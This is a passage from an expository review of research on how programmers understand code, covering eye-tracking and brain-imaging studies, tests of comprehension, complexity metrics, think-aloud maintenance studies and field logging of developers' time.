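People read English prose mostly from left to right and top to bottom, but they have reasons to read code in a different order. In the average-fee program, the computer goes back from line 7 to line 4 each time the librarian types another fee, and a reader who follows the execution has to go back too. A reader who comes across `send_letter` may want to jump to where that function is defined.

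In *Eye Movements in Code Reading*, Busjahn, Bednarik and colleagues (2015) designed measures of how linearly people read, both from one glance to the next and over the whole text, and used them to compare novices with experts. They found that people read code less linearly than prose, and that experts read code less linearly than novices do.

The first finding seems solid, but the second is less certain. Peachock and colleagues repeated the comparison and did not find the difference between more and less experienced readers. *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?*, a later replication with 12 novices and 19 intermediate programmers, agrees with Busjahn and colleagues on the effect of experience. It also raises the question of how much of the jumping comes from the code, since readers have little reason to jump when a program's lines run in the order they appear. Studies using programs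 that differ in this respect could easily reach different answers about experience. Hauser (2024), summing up earlier reviews, says that linear reading of code is limited and occurs mostly among novices, and that experts read faster and pay more attention to the structure.

An expert may read code non-linearly because they have a hypothesis and know where to check it, as Brooks would predict, or because they are tracing the execution, as Pennington would. Researchers can't distinguish these reasons using a measure of linearity, and these findings don't show that jumping around is a skill in itself.

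### Brain imaging of reading with and without cues

Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*, looked for differences in brain activity between top-down and bottom-up comprehension. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that indicate which areas are more active. Eleven people lay in the scanner and read code in a small mirror that fit about 20 lines. They could not scroll because moving would have spoiled the measurement.

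For the bottom-up condition, the researchers replaced descriptive names with neutral ones, such as `result` for a reversed word, so that people had to work through the statements. For the other condition, people studied a set of programs before the scan, then had to say in the scanner whether each snippet did the same thing as one they had studied.

Good cues made this hard to measure, because the signal requires 20 to 30 seconds of steady work and an experienced reader recognises a well-named averaging function almost at once. The researchers scrambled the names to slow people down. They changed the cipher from one snippet to the next because students in a trial had learned to read a fixed one.

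People showed less activity in all the relevant brain areas when they had cues than when they read bottom-up. Siegmund and colleagues take this as evidence that beacons make comprehension easier. That's reasonable, but people had also seen the cued programs shortly before, and may have found them easier just because they recognised them. The researchers also tested beacons directly by varying whether the cued programs had meaningful names and a tidy layout, and found no clear effect of either. In an earlier trial, 81 students said they relied on what they had learned in training whether or not the programs had meaningful names.

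This doesn't show that names and layout are unimportant. Eleven people is a small sample for detecting differences between four versions of the same code. The paper's printed example of a version without beacons also still has variables called `sum` and `average`, which hint at what the code does. Older experiments on layout found some benefit. Siegmund's survey of the field cites work by Miara and colleagues in which readers did best when code inside loops and conditionals was indented by two to four spaces.

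### From one screen to a large system

The programs in these experiments were about 8 to 30 lines long, and participants did not have to search for the relevant code. The Linux kernel is about 2.9 million times as long as one of Hofmeister's snippets. Many of the test programs were textbook algorithms, such as sorting and binary search, familiar to anyone with a computing degree. Experts can recognise beacons only for things they already know. Much of a large system does not follow such standard patterns, and an experienced programmer who is new to graphics drivers may recognise the important cues there little better than a novice.

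The size of the naming effect in a large system is hard to predict. Hofmeister and colleagues suspect that it is larger than in their experiments, because the time saved on 15 lines could add up to hours or weeks across the whole system. But they point out that people who work on one system for long may learn its abbreviations, as every programmer learns that `i` is a loop counter. If so, bad names would slow newcomers considerably but experienced maintainers very little. The experiments can't settle this, because all the participants were new to the code.

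Brooks's theory may apply to large codebases better than the experiments do. A reader who starts from a hypothesis can ignore most of the program, which is the only practical way to approach 43 million lines. His standard of complete understanding, with every line accounted for, does not carry over. Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues suggest in *GazePrinter* that size also changes the reading strategy. People may read a short program from the bottom up whatever they already know, but in a large one they are more likely to read only what the task requires. If this is right, experiments that use snippets are poorly suited to observing top-down reading.

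A few eye-tracking studies have moved to larger programs. Abid, Bryant and colleagues recorded five experts and thirteen novices reading code from large open-source Java projects. Participants mainly summarised single methods (Java's name for functions), so the study used realistic code but mostly tested how they understood small pieces of it.

Kuang and colleagues tested whether novices can follow an expert's reading path. They recorded where experienced programmers looked during comprehension tasks, then displayed those patterns in an ordinary code editor for novices doing the same tasks. Forty novices worked on two Java codebases, each larger than a snippet but smaller than an industrial system. When shown the experts' gaze patterns, novices moved through the files in an order closer to the experts'. They also seemed to need less time and mental effort, though the evidence for that was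 weaker.

Following a more expert path through code does not necessarily improve understanding. In an experiment that Kuang and colleagues describe, Park and colleagues tested 62 people and found that highlighting the blocks of a program changed where novices looked but made no lasting difference to how well they understood it. Earlier researchers reported benefits from guiding people's eyes. Bednarik and colleagues guided 30 students through two programs along a path based on theory, and Cheng and colleagues showed 39 people where others had looked while checking code for faults. However, every program in both experiments fitted in a single file.

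The method also needs an expert who has already read the same code for the same purpose. This may suit a company that hires often and gives new people similar first tasks, but it would be harder to arrange for a fault that nobody has investigated.

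## Tests of understanding, and whether complexity metrics predict difficulty

Researchers can't observe comprehension directly, so they infer it from evidence such as answers, response times or brain scans. They usually give programmers a task and measure the result. For example, they might ask people to predict what a program will print, then measure how many get it right or how long they take.

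Any of these tests can mislead, because some people do well without understanding the code and others do badly despite understanding it. The examples below use `late_fee`, the average-fee program and `prepare`, the function that sorts loans.

| Test | Doing well without understanding | Doing badly despite understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Familiar grammar helps people guess lines | Renaming one variable loses every line that contains it |
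| Questions | Guessing yes or no is right half the time | The wording is vague, or asks about a detail the reader sensibly skipped |
| Predicting the output | A reader turns 3, 10, 5 into 10, 5, 3 step by step and never notices that `prepare` sorts | The reader slips in the arithmetic |
| Filling in a missing line | Habit supplies `total = 0` | The reader writes a line that works but isn't the one the researcher removed |
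| Changing the code | Someone doubles the maximum fee by replacing both 600s and reads nothing else | The reader sees the fault but can't think of a repair |
| Time taken | The reader guesses quickly | The reader checks the answer twice |
| Self-rating | The reader is sure of a wrong interpretation | The reader is modest |
| Brain and eye measurements | The reader relaxes because the code looks easy, and gets it wrong | Tiredness or movement distorts the signal |

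Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2023), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, consider recall and changing code less suitable than the other tasks for testing comprehension. Recall has the weaknesses listed in the table. Repairing a fault takes problem-solving as well as comprehension, so a failed repair could reflect a lack of either. A working change may also be weak evidence that its author understood the code, since output and comprehension diverged in a trial of the AI coding assistant Copilot.

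### What 95 experiments had in common

Wyrich and his co-authors catalogued 95 studies, published between 1979 and 2019, in which people had to understand particular lines of code. They left out studies of top-down comprehension, reasoning that it may need different experiments.

The studies had a median of 34 participants, with a range of 5 to 277. Just over half of the studies used only students, and fewer than one in ten used only professionals. Almost half used Java. Researchers most often wrote the code themselves, and only three studies used code from a company's private projects.

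The studies used short code, though researchers differed on the right length. Hansen and colleagues used programs of 3 to 24 lines, Scalabrino and colleagues aimed for 30 to 70, and Castelhano and colleagues thought 50 to 100 was ideal. Five studies required code that fitted on the screen without much scrolling. Many researchers listed the short length of their code as a limitation.

In 77 of the 95 studies, participants had to provide information about the code. They answered questions in 33 studies, predicted output in 26 and wrote or spoke a summary in 22. Correctness was the most common measure, used in 70 studies. More than a quarter of the papers from 2010 to 2019 included physiological measurements. Over a third of the 95 studies used only one measure of comprehension.

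No two experiments were quite alike, and Wyrich and colleagues suspect this is partly because researchers have no agreed theory to work from. The theories of the 1980s seldom influenced the choice of task. For example, Pennington's distinction between a program model and a situation model implies that researchers should decide which of the two a question is meant to test, but hardly any did. None of the 95 studies examined the effects of understanding, such as whether people who understand code better also estimate more accurately how long a change will take.

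In his thesis, *Evidence for the Design of Code Comprehension Experiments*, Wyrich (2023) argues that researchers and reviewers mostly judge the design of such experiments by intuition. He cites a survey of 79 reviewers and editors, some of whom would reject a paper on principle if it prioritized tight experimental control.

### Whether the measures agree

In *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues checked how much evidence supports the caveats that researchers attach to their own results. They found 409 caveats in the same 95 papers, only 31 of them with a reference to supporting evidence. They then searched for studies about the three most common caveats, and two of the researchers graded the strength of each study.

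The evidence was clearest for programming experience, with 37 studies finding that it affects comprehension and 12 finding that it doesn't. Some of the 12 tested only students, whose experience varied little. Six studies found that program length affects comprehension, and seven found that it doesn't. All six that found an effect included students, while every study with only experts found none. This suggests that length matters more to novices, but 13 studies is a small sample.

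The third caveat matters most for comparing experiments. Five studies found that different measures of comprehension do not correlate, and two found that they do. If the time programmers take and the number of questions they answer correctly measure different things, two teams could test the same code and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

One way to choose between measures is to compare them with an outside standard. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, used the judgement of five experienced software engineers, who ranked eight Java methods from easiest to hardest. The engineers first worked alone, then read each other's anonymous reasons and ranked the methods again, and finally discussed their remaining disagreements in an online forum. They disagreed on the order of 13 of the 28 possible pairs of methods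 in the first round and four in the last.

Next, 44 computer science students read the same methods, answered questions about them and rated their difficulty. The researchers turned the results into 14 measures, ranked the methods by each one and compared these rankings with the engineers'. On their scale, 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

The time students took to predict a method's output agreed best, at 0.86, so the two rankings conflicted on only about two of the 28 pairs. The time they took to write a summary reached 0.71, and their own ratings of how hard each method was reached only 0.50. Questions about syntax, such as whether a certain name appeared in a condition, did worst, at −0.37 for correct answers and −0.21 for time. A reader can answer that example by looking for the word.

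Arvan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies built on syntax questions may have measured how fast people find things in code. That is plausible, but eight methods are weak evidence for it. Only the five strongest correlations were statistically significant, so the negative ones could be due to chance. The engineers' ranking is also an opinion, and some of their agreement may have come from discussion. There is a stronger case for timing people as they work out what code does, at least for self-contained methods of about 20 lines.

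### Two complexity metrics, worked out by hand

Testing people is slow, and companies with millions of lines would like a program to find the difficult parts. A complexity metric is a number computed from code that is meant to say how hard the code is to understand or maintain. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It treats a function as a map of places connected by one-way roads. Each place, or node, is a step or a decision, and each road, or edge, leads to a step that can come next. The formula is

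M = E − N + 2

where E is the number of edges and N the number of nodes. Here is the sorting function again.

```
1  function prepare(loans):
2      n = number of loans
3      repeat n times:
4          for i from 1 to n − 1:
5              if loans[i].days_late is less than loans[i + 1].days_late:
6                  spare = loans[i]
7                  loans[i] = loans[i + 1]
8                  loans[i + 1] = spare
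```

| Node | What can come next |
|---|---|
| A: count the loans (line 2) | B |
| B: is there another pass to make? (line 3) | C if yes, F if no |
| C: is there another pair in this pass? (line 4) | D if yes, B if no |
| D: is the first loan less late than the second? (line 5) | E if yes, C if no |
| E: swap the two loans (lines 6 to 8) | C |
| F: end | nothing |

There are six nodes and eight edges, so M is 8 − 6 + 2 = 4. A quicker way to get the same answer is to count the two-way choices and add one. `late_fee` has four such choices and therefore scores 5. (This is less than the number of paths through it, which is nine.)

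Critics of McCabe's metric point out that it ignores nesting, meaning structures placed inside other structures. A list of twelve separate cases, one for each month, scores 12, although anyone can read it at a glance. In 2017 SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, introduced Cognitive Complexity to deal with this. It has three rules:

- Ignore constructs that merely shorten the code.
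- Add one for each break in the straight top-to-bottom flow, such as a loop or a condition. A whole list of cases counts as one break.
- Add one more for every level of nesting around a loop or condition.

Cognitive Complexity gives `prepare` a score of 6, adding 1 for the outer loop, 2 for the inner loop and 3 for the condition inside both. `late_fee` also scores 6, from four conditions and two "otherwise" branches with no nesting. McCabe's metric rates `late_fee` as the harder function, while Cognitive Complexity rates the two as equal. The score for the list of months drops from 12 under McCabe's metric to 1 under Cognitive Complexity.

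Neither metric's score changes if a programmer replaces every name with a single letter, although single-letter names slowed Hofmeister's developers. Line 15 of `late_fee` sends the reader to another function, but this adds nothing to either score.

SonarSource's own evidence was that developers in 22 open-source projects usually fixed the code its tool flagged, an acceptance rate of 77 per cent. This shows that developers take the warnings seriously, but not that the flagged code was harder to understand.

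### Tests of metrics against people

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019), the largest test of individual metrics, found almost no relationship between 121 metrics and how well people understood code. Most of the metrics described the code itself, such as its length and McCabe's number, while 11 described its documentation and five the reader's experience. Sixty-three people, mostly students, each studied up to eight pieces of Java and said whether they understood each one. If they said yes, they had to answer three questions about it. The researchers timed everyone.

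None of the 121 metrics the study tested captured what people understood or what they thought they understood. The study extended a 2017 experiment with 46 participants, and the conclusion stayed the same when the number of evaluations rose from 324 to 444.

Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of a difficulty that such metrics don't measure. A four-line fragment fetches a cookie and attaches it to a request. Its lines are short and its names are clear, so it would score well on every readability metric. But a developer who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the function that fetches the cookie may fail or return nothing.

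Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the 2017 data in 2018 and were more hopeful. They used LASSO regression, which combines many predictors and drops those that add little, to sort evaluations into "understandable" and "not understandable". They found that the combined metrics had some predictive power and suggested that more data might produce a useful metric. Scalabrino and colleagues then tried combinations on their larger data set. These did better than single metrics, but not well enough for practical use.

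The two teams disagree more about the prospects than about the result. Part of the difficulty is that Scalabrino's participants read only 50 pieces of code between them, so the 444 evaluations contain only 50 different values of each metric. That is far too few to choose reliably among more than a hundred metrics.

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner reported better results for Cognitive Complexity in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020). They found 56 relevant experiments and obtained usable data from ten of them, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations. They computed how each measure of comprehension varied with the score. If the metric works, programmers should take longer on code with a high score, answer fewer questions about it correctly and rate it as less clear.

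| Measure | Experiments | Combined correlation | Range across results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of clarity | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

The correlation with time is large by the usual standards of such research, while the correlation with correct answers is close to zero. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers may spend longer on difficult code until they get it right. This would also fit the 2026 finding that time taken is a better measure of difficulty than the number of correct answers.

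Metrics may also predict one kind of understanding but not another. Kasto and Whalley compared five metrics with the exam answers of 93 students on a first Java course. Some, including McCabe's number, correlated with how well students worked out a program's output by hand, but none correlated with how well students explained in plain English what a program did. A program with more branches takes more work to trace, but its purpose isn't necessarily harder to see.

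### Why size gets in the way

The correlation of 0.54 may arise simply because code with a high score tends to be long. Suppose a programmer pastes a second copy of the sorting loops into `prepare` to sort another list. The function nearly doubles in length, McCabe's number goes from 4 to 7, and Cognitive Complexity goes from 6 to 12. Readers need more time because there is more to read. Across many such functions, both metrics would predict reading time, but so would a line count.

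A metric is worth computing only if it predicts difficulty better than the line count does. To show that, researchers have to compare code of similar length or control for length statistically. Muñoz Barón and colleagues correlated the score with each measure directly, so their figures can't show how much of the effect is due to length. The pattern in their table is also what one would expect from length alone. Börstler and colleagues, whose data they used, had noticed that people made up for longer code by spending more time on it.

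Length doesn't fully explain difficulty, however. Arvan and colleagues chose methods of 18 to 22 lines, and their engineers still largely agreed on which were hard. The engineers ranked a method for computing an angle second hardest. It divides one number by another and then checks whether the result is different from itself. The check can succeed because computers represent the result of dividing zero by zero as a special value that is unequal to everything, including itself. A reader who doesn't know this may be stuck for minutes, but McCabe's metric counts the check as one two-way choice, the same as any other.

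The evidence from brain scans on how much length matters is inconclusive. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe an early study in which Peitek and colleagues measured signs of concentration in students working out the output of 12 short programs. Line counts had the weakest relation to concentration. DepDegree, which counts how many earlier steps each step takes its values from, had one of the strongest. Higher values of McCabe's number went with less concentration, the opposite of what one would expect. Peitek and colleagues warned that the sample was small and that they hadn't chosen the programs to test metrics.

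Peitek and colleagues tested complexity metrics in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (2021). They linked the length of a program's text to readers' attention, and the size of its vocabulary (the number of different names and symbols it contains) to working memory load. They concluded that metrics explain what happens in readers' heads only to a limited degree.

### Complexity in a whole system

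Each of these tests covers a single piece of code, but a system can be hard to understand even if all its functions score well. For example, no score for `late_fee` would reveal its stolen-card fault.

Dan Sturtevant looked for this kind of complexity in his MIT thesis, *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity* (2013). He studied successive versions of one company's product and measured how its files depended on each other, directly and through other files. A change to one file can affect only a few others in a well-divided system, but a large share of the code in a tangled one.

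He compared these measurements with the company's records. Developers who worked in the more tangled parts were less productive, and more of them left the company. Those parts also had more defects for their size.

This evidence comes from real work on a large system, unlike that from the laboratory experiments, but it is indirect evidence about comprehension because Sturtevant measured what developers produced. Tangled code might slow people down because they can't follow it, or because every change to it needs more testing and more agreement with colleagues. Some of the hardest jobs may also end up in the most tangled files. One company's records can't fully separate these explanations.

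## Think-aloud studies of programmers changing unfamiliar code

In think-aloud studies, programmers say what they are thinking while they work, and researchers analyse the transcripts to learn how they chose what to read and which wrong ideas they had along the way. A test of understanding shows only what they learned from the code. The task is usually to change a program the participant did not write, so these studies provide direct evidence on whether programmers have to understand a whole program before changing part of it.

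### From speech to data

During a session the researcher says as little as possible, apart from reminding people to keep talking. Afterwards the researchers assign each statement in the transcript to a category. In *Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software*, Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo (1999) classified one programmer's remark, "So clearly what this does is just flip a logical flag", as chunking. They classified the assumption that two spellings of a value meant the same thing as a hypothesis. Researchers can then count each kind of action and look for recurring sequences.

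Asking programmers how they work is less reliable than having them think aloud. Vans (1996), in *A Multi-Level Code Comprehension Model for Large Scale Software*, first tried giving an expert maintenance engineer a questionnaire, with questions such as at what point he used loops and sequences to understand code. He often gave textbook answers, which suggested to her that he was describing the method he had learned was correct rather than what he did.

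Vans names two problems with thinking aloud. First, coding the transcripts may be subjective, so researchers often have a second person code part of them independently and usually expect about 90 per cent agreement. Second, talking may change the work. According to the studies Vans cites, it slows people down but alters little else, provided they only report what is already on their minds. Asking people for reasons they wouldn't normally think about can alter the task itself. In Pennington's experiment, programmers' understanding shifted more towards the program's purpose when they thought aloud. Transcripts also probably underrepresent the quickest parts of comprehension, because an expert who recognises a sorting routine at a glance may have nothing to say about it.

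### Letovsky's questions and conjectures

For *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987), first presented at a workshop in 1986, Stanley Letovsky recorded what professional programmers said while working on an existing program. Their questions and conjectures about the code seemed to drive the work. The conjectures ranged from wild guesses to near certainties.

Letovsky divided the conjectures into three types. A why conjecture is about the purpose of a design choice. For example, a programmer reading `late_fee` might guess, "They probably cap the fee so that nobody is afraid to bring a book back." A how conjecture is about the way the program achieves something, such as "`send_letter` must look up the address first." A what conjecture is about what a thing is, such as "`debt` is everything the member owes."

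He built a model of comprehension from these observations. Von Mayrhauser and Vans, in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, describe it as having a knowledge base, a mental model and an assimilation process. The knowledge base holds what the programmer already knows about programming and about the program's subject. The assimilation process builds the mental model by matching the code and its documents against the knowledge base.

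The mental model has three layers. For `late_fee`, the specification layer contains the program's goals, such as charging for late books and blocking people who owe too much. The implementation layer contains the functions and data. The annotation layer links each goal to the code that achieves it, for example linking "block people who owe too much" to lines 12 to 17. A reader who is still working through the program has some incomplete links, such as a goal whose code they haven't found yet. Letovsky called these dangling purpose units.

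Brooks described programmers as working down from hypotheses, and Pennington described them as working up from the order of execution. Letovsky called them opportunistic because he thought they work in either direction, depending on which seems likely to teach them the most at that moment. His model fits the transcripts better than a fixed direction does, but it is vaguer. Von Mayrhauser and Vans point out that it gives no detail on how assimilation works, so it can't predict which direction a particular programmer will take.

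### Reading the whole program or only the relevant parts

Letovsky also worked on the best-known think-aloud study of maintenance. *Mental models and software maintenance* (Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues, 1987) analysed videotapes of experienced programmers enhancing a personnel database program. (Other researchers usually cite this as Littman's study, after David Littman, the first author of the 1986 version.) Some programmers used a systematic strategy, tracing the flow of data through the program to understand its overall behaviour before changing it. Others used an as-needed strategy, in which they tried to locate the parts that had to change and studied only those.

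In Vans and colleagues' summary of the results, the systematic readers were more successful at changing the program. The as-needed readers understood it incompletely, so their changes were prone to error.

*Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (Letovsky and Soloway, 1986) explains how this can happen. Some programming plans are delocalised: their parts are scattered through the program, and a maintainer who relies only on local clues can misread them. In the library program's stolen-card fault, for example, line 17 looks sensible to someone who reads only `late_fee`.

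However, the researchers identified the strategies by analyzing the tapes and did not assign programmers to them. More careful or more able programmers may have preferred to read systematically, in which case some of their success would be due to their care or ability. The study therefore doesn't show that an as-needed reader would do better if told to trace the whole program first.

### Koenemann and Robertson's text formatter

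*Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (Koenemann and Robertson, 1991) reported almost the opposite behaviour. Its 12 participants had 4 to 15 years of programming experience and routinely worked with large programs. The program was a 636-line text formatter in Pascal, with a short main part and 39 functions and procedures. It had no comments, but it came with a separate description of each function, six charts of the program's structure and three general descriptions.

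Each person had one of four changes to make:

- Add boldface text.
- Centre headers and footers.
- Change how underlining works.
- Change the default footer.

The programmers asked for one piece of code or one document at a time, and the experimenter recorded the order of their requests. The changes took 15 to 44 minutes, with an average of 28.

Nobody read systematically. On average, participants looked at a fifth of the functions, which contained less than a third of the lines. No one studied more than about half of the code, and one person read only a tenth. They also never saw any mention of 24 per cent of the functions, which is a minimum because they often skimmed and could have missed a reference.

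Koenemann and Robertson explain these choices in terms of three kinds of relevance. Directly relevant code is what programmers have to change or want to copy. For example, everyone with a boldface or underlining task read the underlining procedure, and nobody else did. Code of intermediate relevance interacts with the code that has to change, and programmers studied it only if they noticed the interaction and thought they needed to understand it. Strategically relevant material, such as the charts and the main program, helps programmers find the other relevant code, so they used it early and seldom read it closely.

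The programmers relied heavily on names in this search. Three people had to centre the headers and footers, and after a while they guessed that the procedure `page` must print the footer, because a footer appears when a new page starts. That led all three to `putfoot`. Two of them guessed that there was a matching `puthead` before they had seen it, and one of the two explained that "you like to believe other programmers are rational". Across all four tasks, Koenemann and Robertson found only two cases in which someone worked intensively through the execution of a piece of code.

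People mostly treated the descriptions as a last resort. Many said they had had bad experiences with useless documentation, and one person gave up on the descriptions after finding a single misleading one.

### Why the two results differ

Koenemann and Robertson attribute the difference to size, because their program was significantly larger than the personnel database. This is plausible, since reading all 636 lines at five seconds a line would take 53 minutes, almost twice as long as the average person took to find the right place and make the change. The time needed for systematic reading grows with the whole program, while the time needed for as-needed reading depends more on the change. At the same rate, reading the whole Linux kernel would take decades of full-time work.

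Size doesn't remove the risk, though. Koenemann and Robertson's programmers generally did well, but they missed some interactions between distant parts, the weakness Letovsky and Soloway described. The relevance strategy makes such mistakes likely, since people can't decide to study an interaction they haven't noticed. Koenemann and Robertson argue that most of the missed interactions would have been obvious at once if the programmers could have run the changed program. That is true of a footer in the wrong place but much less true of the stolen-card fault, because few people testing a change to the late fees would think of returning a book on a stolen card.

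The task and the instructions also matter. Changing a default footer requires much less knowledge of a program than adding a new style of text. Koenemann and Robertson told people to work in an efficient, structured way, which may have discouraged them from exploring. One participant asked for an overview first because he assumed an employer would want the job done right, but said he would go straight to the chart if speed mattered. Participants also had to explain each request for information, and according to Vans, this kind of extra reasoning can alter a task.

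Littman's study compared how well people changed the program, while Koenemann and Robertson mainly measured how much people read. Programmers may well prefer to read as needed and sometimes make worse changes as a result.

Robillard, Coelho and Murphy's *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code* (2004) suggests a way between the two strategies. In this small exploratory study, developers changed a medium-sized open-source system, and the successful ones investigated it more methodically than the others. Some developers who skimmed the code overlooked relevant parts in front of them. Programmers can be methodical without reading the whole system if they plan what to look for and read what they find carefully. On this evidence, the systematic strategy may help more because programmers read carefully than because they read everything.

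### The integrated model

Von Mayrhauser and Vans wanted to know how people work on systems too large to read. When they surveyed the field in 1995, they found only one experiment on code of more than 40,000 lines. They thought that each existing theory described only part of what programmers do. Their integrated model combines the top-down account of Soloway and his colleagues with Pennington's program and situation models.

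| Component | What it contains | Example from the library program |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down model (also called the domain model) | What a program of this type must do, and the goals and guesses that follow from that | A lending system has to charge for late books, so some function must work out the fee |
| Situation model | What the code does, described without reference to the programming language | Multiply the delay by a rate, limit the result and add it to the debt |
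| Program model | The statements and the order in which they run | If `fee` is more than 600, line 11 sets it to 600, and then line 12 runs |
| Knowledge base | Long-term knowledge that the other three use and add to | How libraries work, what a running total looks like, what the language's symbols mean |

A programmer can switch to any of the first three at any time. Suppose they are reading `prepare` line by line, building a program model, and notice the swap. They guess that the function sorts something, which moves them to the top-down model, and they look for the comparison that would show whether the order is ascending or descending. If they run into code they don't recognise, they go back to reading line by line.

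Vans tested the model on 11 professional engineers doing their real work, including fixing faults, adding functions and moving a program to another type of computer. The average system had between 50,000 and 80,000 lines, and a few were much larger. Sessions typically lasted two hours, which is too short to get to know such a system, so she chose people with different amounts of experience with the code, from those who had never seen it to one who had worked with it for several years.

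The engineers switched levels 1,502 times in total, or about 137 times each, which is more than once a minute. Those with little knowledge of the system averaged 175 switches, those with some knowledge 122, and those with a lot 104. Vans suggests that people who know a system well have already made most of the connections between levels.

Which models the engineers switched between depended on what they already knew. Two engineers knew the programming language but not the application domain, and 57 per cent of their switches were between the program and situation models, the two levels closest to the code. Among the five who knew both, 44 per cent of switches were directly between the top-down and program models. Engineers who know the domain can apparently go straight from "a system like this must do X" to the code that does it, whereas those new to it have to build up their understanding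 from the code.

Vans also counted how often people referred to each level, according to how much code they were trying to understand.

| What the engineer was trying to understand | Program model | Situation model | Top-down model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module (a single part of a program) | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| Several modules | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| A whole program | 29% | 20% | 51% |
| A whole system | 22% | 21% | 57% |

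She concludes that people have to work at a higher level of abstraction as the amount of code grows. But each row describes only two or three people, and the two engineers who were new to their domain are both in the first row. Their lack of knowledge would have kept them working close to the code regardless of how much of it there was. The third person in that row is better evidence for her conclusion, because he knew both the language and the domain and still made 73 per cent of his references to the program model.

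That engineer also read systematically, working through his one module block by block. The engineer moving software to another type of computer worked opportunistically, pursuing a series of goals by forming and checking hypotheses. So people who work on large systems do sometimes read systematically, but within a part they have already chosen.

### Four engineers looking for faults

Vans and colleagues later examined the four engineers who were working on faults, who made 206 hypotheses between them. In Letovsky's categories, 112 were about what something was, 85 were about how it worked, and only 9 were about why it was designed that way. The researchers worry that so few were about why, because someone who repairs a fault without knowing the reason for a design may damage the design. The engineers may not have cared about the reasons, or may have thought it hopeless to look for them. Vans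 and colleagues also consider whether people need to know what a program does before they can ask why.

The engineers confirmed 83 of these hypotheses, disproved 30 and abandoned 93. The number abandoned doesn't fit Brooks's view that programmers seldom abandon a hypothesis, but instead look for another way to confirm it. Iris Vessey had earlier found that experts let go of doubtful ideas more easily than novices. The details of two sessions are consistent with her finding, since each engineer mostly abandoned hypotheses in the area he knew best and held on to them longer elsewhere.

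One of the two programmers was an expert in the programming language but knew little about communication protocols, the subject of the program he was repairing. He worked up from the code in small steps and spent 55 actions establishing what one acronym meant. His main hypothesis about the fault turned out to be wrong. The other knew his program's subject well but not the language, and began with three hypotheses about the system's behaviour. His knowledge did not guarantee a quick result either, and he abandoned one line of inquiry after 104 actions.

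### What the integrated model does not predict

The finding that programmers switch levels depends partly on how the researchers coded the actions. They assigned every action to one of three levels and counted a switch whenever two successive actions fell into different levels, so even a random sequence would contain many switches. The four engineers who worked on faults divided their 1,485 actions fairly evenly among the levels. In random order, about two-thirds of the steps from one action to the next would have been switches, but only 562, or 38 per cent, were. The engineers therefore tended to stay at one level for a few actions at a time, which suggests that the levels correspond to something in how they work.

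The integrated model is still hard to refute because it lets people start anywhere and move in any direction, so it fits almost every transcript. An experiment could contradict Pennington's theory, which implies that readers of unfamiliar code build the program model first. The integrated model also doesn't predict when a programmer will switch, which part of the code they will open next, how long the task will take or whether the change will be correct. Vans and colleagues calculated the probability of each switch for each of the four engineers, but these figures describe past sessions and differ from one person to another.

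Vans proposed one measure that could be tested on new people, the ratio of hypotheses a person makes to the number of times they use existing knowledge. As she expected, the three engineers who knew their systems best had three of the four lowest ratios. But the two highest belonged to experts in both the language and the domain. They were trying to understand the code in general, with no specific change to make, so the ratio seems to depend on the task as much as on expertise.

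The same difficulty affects all of her comparisons, because each of the 11 engineers did a different job on different code. Grouping them by prior knowledge also involves judgement. Vans describes one engineer as having "some" knowledge of his client-server system, but the 1999 paper describes his knowledge as "significant". Moving him changes the averages only slightly, from 122 and 104 switches to 121 and 110. Vans calculated that an experiment would need 36 groups of people to separate the effects of task, expertise and prior knowledge, which she thought was probably unrealistic for work on large systems.

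## Interviews and field observation: how professionals understand whole systems

Researchers have also studied how developers divide up a working week and come to know a whole system, which a think-aloud session can't show. Some have installed software that records what developers do at their computers, and others have interviewed experienced developers about their work.

### How much time goes to comprehension

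Researchers long repeated an estimate, based mostly on anecdotal evidence, that programmers spend half their time understanding code. Minelli, Mocci and Lanza tried to measure this in *I Know What You Did Last Summer* (2015) by logging every keystroke, click and mouse movement in Pharo, a Smalltalk programming environment. Eighteen volunteers worked on their own projects and recorded 738 sessions, or 197 hours.

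A recorder can't detect thinking, so the researchers inferred it from pauses. They grouped keystrokes and mouse movements into bursts and counted any gap of more than a second between bursts as understanding, on the theory that people need about that long to stop acting and start reflecting. A gap of more than five minutes ended the session. If a programmer typed line 10 of `late_fee` in four seconds, stopped for twenty, and typed line 11 in three, that would count as seven seconds of editing and twenty of understanding. The researchers also counted time spent inspecting values in a running program as understanding. They did the same with time spent moving the mouse without clicking, because their screen recordings showed that people often follow the text with the pointer as they read.

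In *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), Xia, Bao and colleagues applied much the same rule to 78 professionals at two Chinese outsourcing companies. They recorded the developers for two weeks as they worked on seven projects ranging from 300,000 to 11 million lines.

| | Minelli and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18, of whom 7 were professionals | 78 professionals |
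| Time recorded | 197 hours | 3,148 hours |
| Programs recorded | One programming environment | Programming environments, web browsers and document editors |
| Comprehension | 70% | 58% |
| Navigation | 4% | 24% |
| Editing | 5% | 5% |
| Everything else | 22% | 13% |

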